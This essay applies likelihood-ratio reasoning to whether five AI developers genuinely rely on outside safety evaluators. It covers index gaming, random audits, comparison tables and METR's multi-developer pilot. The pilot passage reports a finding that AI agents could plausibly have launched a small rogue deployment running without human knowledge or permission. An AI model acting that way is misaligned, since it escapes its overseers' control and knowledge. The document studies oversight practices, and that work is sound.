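The third and fourth signs could reasonably swap places, since a long record of obeying rulings against the developer's interests would be better evidence than a generous contract nobody has used. Pledges come last partly because developers can withdraw them. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that a review panel found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped commitments to pause development at specified danger thresholds.

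The strongest evidence that a developer relies on outside evaluators is that it postponed a finished model on an evaluator's advice, even though its own engineers disagreed and the public knew nothing of the advice. If 20 per cent of developers that rely on evaluators would do this, but only 2 per cent of those that use them for show, then seeing it should raise a 30 per cent estimate that the developer relies on them to 81 per cent, because the behaviour is 10 times as likely in the first group.

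Proof that a developer deliberately hid a serious finding from its own evaluator, or punished an employee for truthfully reporting one, would be a much worse sign than ignoring such advice. A sincere developer may ignore advice because it thinks the evaluator is wrong, but a developer that wants outside findings has hardly any reason to do either of the other two things. If such proof has a ratio of 0.1, it lowers the estimate from 30 per cent to 4.

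### Gaming

Once developers know which signs observers look for, they can produce them with little effort. Suppose 60 per cent of genuine developers and 20 per cent of performers adopt at least four fifths of a reviewer's recommendations. The ratio of the two rates is 3, so seeing this level of adoption raises a 30 per cent estimate that a developer is genuine to 56 per cent. Performers then learn to commission reviews of topics where the recommendations will be easy to adopt, and 50 per cent of them reach the same level. The ratio drops to 1.2 and the estimate rises only to 34 per cent, even for a genuine developer that has changed nothing.

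Public rankings have a milder version of this problem. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 questions about what they disclose. After seeing their draft scores, companies supplied corrections and new information, and the average rose by nearly 10 points. This is legitimate and informs the public, but it means the score partly measures effort spent on the index. Five members of the Frontier Model Forum finished in the exact middle of the ranking. Wan and colleagues suggest that large developers want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to seek a high one.

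The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index rewrote many of its questions, and the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41. The report interprets the fall as a real decline in transparency, though some of it may come from the new questions. Changing the questions makes an index harder to game but also makes its scores harder to compare from year to year.

Choosing the topic at random is a stronger defence. Suppose only three of a developer's ten monitoring systems are in order. If the developer steers the reviewer to two of those three, it is certain to pass. If the reviewer draws two of the ten at random, the chance that both are in order is 3/10 × 2/9, or about 7 per cent. A developer with good reasons to exclude some systems could do so before the draw and publish how many it excluded.

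Outsiders can also check fixes by sampling. If a developer reports 20 fixes and 5 of them don't work, a reviewer who tests 5 at random has an 81 per cent chance of finding at least one failure. The developer shouldn't know in advance which fixes the reviewer will test.

A narrow scope is easier to notice if the reviewer publishes the requests the developer refused, as Transluce plans to do at OpenAI. As with recommendations, the reviewer should write this list before discussing it with the company.

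When the law requires a practice, following it is no longer a sign that a developer takes auditing seriously. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Illinois will require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. The auditor's payment cannot depend on the result, and the auditor will see unredacted versions of the documents the developer publishes under the law.

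### METR's pilot with four developers

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the closest thing to a single test of several developers. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI agents. METR wrote a private report for each company, which then approved what non-public information METR could disclose, but the companies had no right to approve the public report. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", meaning agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it highly robust.

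The terms made joining fairly safe for companies. A company could leave without an announcement at any point before it approved the disclosure of non-public information. It could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about itself, and METR mentioned a redaction only when it thought the redaction was highly relevant to its conclusions. METR tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and acknowledged that its need for good working relationships had affected such choices.

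A performer could therefore have joined, read its private report and left unnoticed if the report was bad. Staying to the end is better evidence than joining, but readers don't know how harsh the private reports were. METR had good reason to offer such gentle terms, since it was asking four rivals to try an unprecedented process. If 60 per cent of genuine developers and 50 per cent of performers would have stayed to the end, the ratio is 1.2.

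Because companies can leave silently, it is also hard to tell why one is absent from the report. xAI isn't among the four companies named, but METR may never have invited it. Amazon isn't there either, although METR elsewhere names it as a partner in piloting such assessments, and it may have joined later. METR tentatively planned a second round for late 2026, and a company named in the first report could not drop out of the second entirely unnoticed.

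### External testing in the two indices

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, asked seven experts to grade nine companies using evidence up to 3 June 2026. For risk assessment, which includes outside testing, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C+, Meta a D+ and xAI a D−. The institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) described external reviews as "far from independent".

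Ranking developers by their number of outside testers would give a different order. Meta named eight organisations that had worked on its Muse Spark model, while Anthropic named only the UK's AI Security Institute for Claude Opus 4.7. But one of Meta's eight was Scale AI, and Wan and colleagues mention Meta's major acquisition of Scale AI. A tester adds little independence when the developer has a large financial interest in it.

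The Future of Life Institute's index recorded independent review of safety evaluations as "not mentioned" for all nine companies, and one of the institute's experts thought Anthropic had a "minimal external footprint". Yet METR had published reviews of two Anthropic risk reports that spring. The mismatch probably arose because this part of the index covered documents about each company's flagship model, whereas METR had reviewed an earlier model and a company-wide report. The institute also warns that it can't verify companies' claims or easily tell poor practice from poor disclosure.

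The transparency index has five questions on risk. Anthropic and OpenAI each earned points on three, Google and Meta on one, and xAI on none. Reporting effort doesn't fully explain these scores, because Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) shows that Google and Meta submitted their own reports, while the researchers had to compile Anthropic's. Anthropic missed the point for outside testing before release because, according to Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, it had named its testers but not disclosed the terms. The scores concern models from 2025, such as Claude 4 and Grok 3, so they are weak evidence about conduct at the end of 2026.

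### Five developers compared

The table compares five developers on the same questions, using the indices, METR's pilot and the cases described earlier. "No public record" means neither the developer nor an outside body appears to have published enough to answer the question.

| Sign | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Took part in METR's pilot | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No public record |
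| Outside testers named for its mid-2026 flagship model | One | At least seven | Three | Eight | No public record |
| Who pays evaluators | Anthropic pays Accenture but not METR | OpenAI offers payment, and some decline | Google pays | No public record | No public record |
| Outside tests finished before wide internal use | No public record | No | No public record | Yes | No public record |
| Who controls publication | METR can publish without approval, SecureBio can't | Varies by agreement. Pre-release results need approval. | Google has the final say over its summaries | No public record | No public record |
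| Response to outside findings on AI | Revised several risk reports | Adopted half of the gpt-oss recommendations | No public record | No public record | No public record |
| Conduct under conflict with evaluators | Published Apollo's advice against an early model | Invited investigators back, later dismissed METR's main contact for disputed reasons | No public record | No public record | No public record |
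| Outside body for complaints | None for AI models | None for AI models | None for AI models | Oversight Board, for social media | None for AI models |

Meta did better than OpenAI on the timing of outside testing. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outsiders finished testing its model only after many OpenAI teams were already using it, so the tests came too late to prevent harm from that use.

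xAI's column is nearly empty. It named no outside testers in its document on Grok 4.1, and it failed to return the institute's survey for the first time. It does pay outsiders who report ordinary security holes, but that programme excludes the model's behaviour. xAI could be using evaluators without saying so. The gaps also overlap, because one decision to disclose little would explain most of them, so they should count as one sign.

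### How the result depends on the ratios

The next table starts every developer at 30 per cent. It gives a central ratio for each sign, followed by a sceptical and a generous one in brackets. All the ratios are judgements. The table omits METR's pilot for Anthropic and OpenAI, and Anthropic's change of position on the acceleration threshold, because these overlap with the later arrangements with METR.

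| Developer | Signs and ratios | Sceptical | Central | Generous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR's access terms 2 (1.3, 3). Correcting its own safety argument in 2025 2 (1.2, 3). Hiring Faculty 0.75 (0.6, 0.9). | 29% | 56% | 78% |
| OpenAI | Terms for the four assessors 1.3 (1, 1.8). Inviting the Hugging Face investigators back 1.5 (1.1, 2). Dismissing three researchers 0.56 (0.4, 1). | 16% | 32% | 61% |
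| Google DeepMind | Taking part in METR's pilot 1.2 (1, 1.5). | 30% | 34% | 39% |
| Meta | Taking part in METR's pilot 1.2 (1, 1.5). Leaving account disputes in Europe unanswered 0.8 (0.5, 1). | 18% | 29% | 39% |
| xAI | Leaving almost no record of outside review 0.6 (0.4, 0.9). | 15% | 20% | 28% |

Anthropic ranks first on the central and generous ratios, but on the sceptical ones it ends slightly below where it started. A sceptic could argue that its good signs all come from its relationship with one evaluator, which a developer using auditors for show might cultivate for the publicity. Similar conduct towards evaluators that Anthropic knows less well, such as SecureBio, would answer this objection.

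Google DeepMind's range is narrow because there is only one weak sign to argue about, not because its attitude is well understood. Its result therefore depends mostly on the starting estimate. A starting estimate of 15 per cent would give Google 17 per cent, and one of 50 would give it 55. With the same starting estimates, Anthropic's central figure would go from 35 to 75 per cent.

Meta's figure depends on whether its behaviour towards a European dispute body for social media predicts its behaviour towards people who test its AI. Different staff probably make the decisions in each area, so the central ratio is closer to 1 than the 0.5 used earlier for social media alone.

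### Whether openness counts against a developer

OpenAI's central figure is slightly below Google DeepMind's, although OpenAI has helped outsiders publish far more about its failures. This looks like an example of a familiar objection, that developers who give evaluators access look worse than those who don't because their faults become public. Without the dismissals, OpenAI's figure would be 46 per cent, and such a dispute is unlikely at a company whose staff rarely talk to evaluators.

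An observer can largely correct for the problem the objection raises by also counting the decision to let evaluators in, though the objection is right about careless comparisons. Suppose two developers each start with a 30 per cent chance of being genuine, and an evaluator offers both the terms METR has at Anthropic. By the earlier guess, half of genuine developers and a quarter of performers would accept. The first developer accepts, for a ratio of 2. The evaluator then publishes a serious fault, which it would find at 60 per cent of genuine developers and 90 per cent of performers, for a ratio of 0.67. The first developer ends at 36 per cent. The second refuses, which also has a ratio of 0.67, and ends at 22 per cent. An observer who counted only the fault would have put the first at 22 per cent and left the second at 30 per cent.

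If the second developer's refusal is secret, as refusals often are, that developer stays at about 30 per cent. The first is still ahead unless the fault is much more typical of performers. If the evaluator would find the fault at only 30 per cent of genuine developers, the first developer falls to 22 per cent and loses its lead because it was open. That figure may be correct, but the comparison is unfair to the first developer because nobody has looked for the same fault at the second.

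Openness can also have drawbacks for developers. Wan and colleagues point out that reporting risks may expose a company to lawsuits from people its models harm. METR's gentle terms reduced such drawbacks for the four companies in its pilot, but they also hid the refusals and withdrawals that an observer would need to see. As a compromise, evaluators could publish, perhaps a year later, which developers they had approached and which had declined. A developer with a good reason for declining could then give it.
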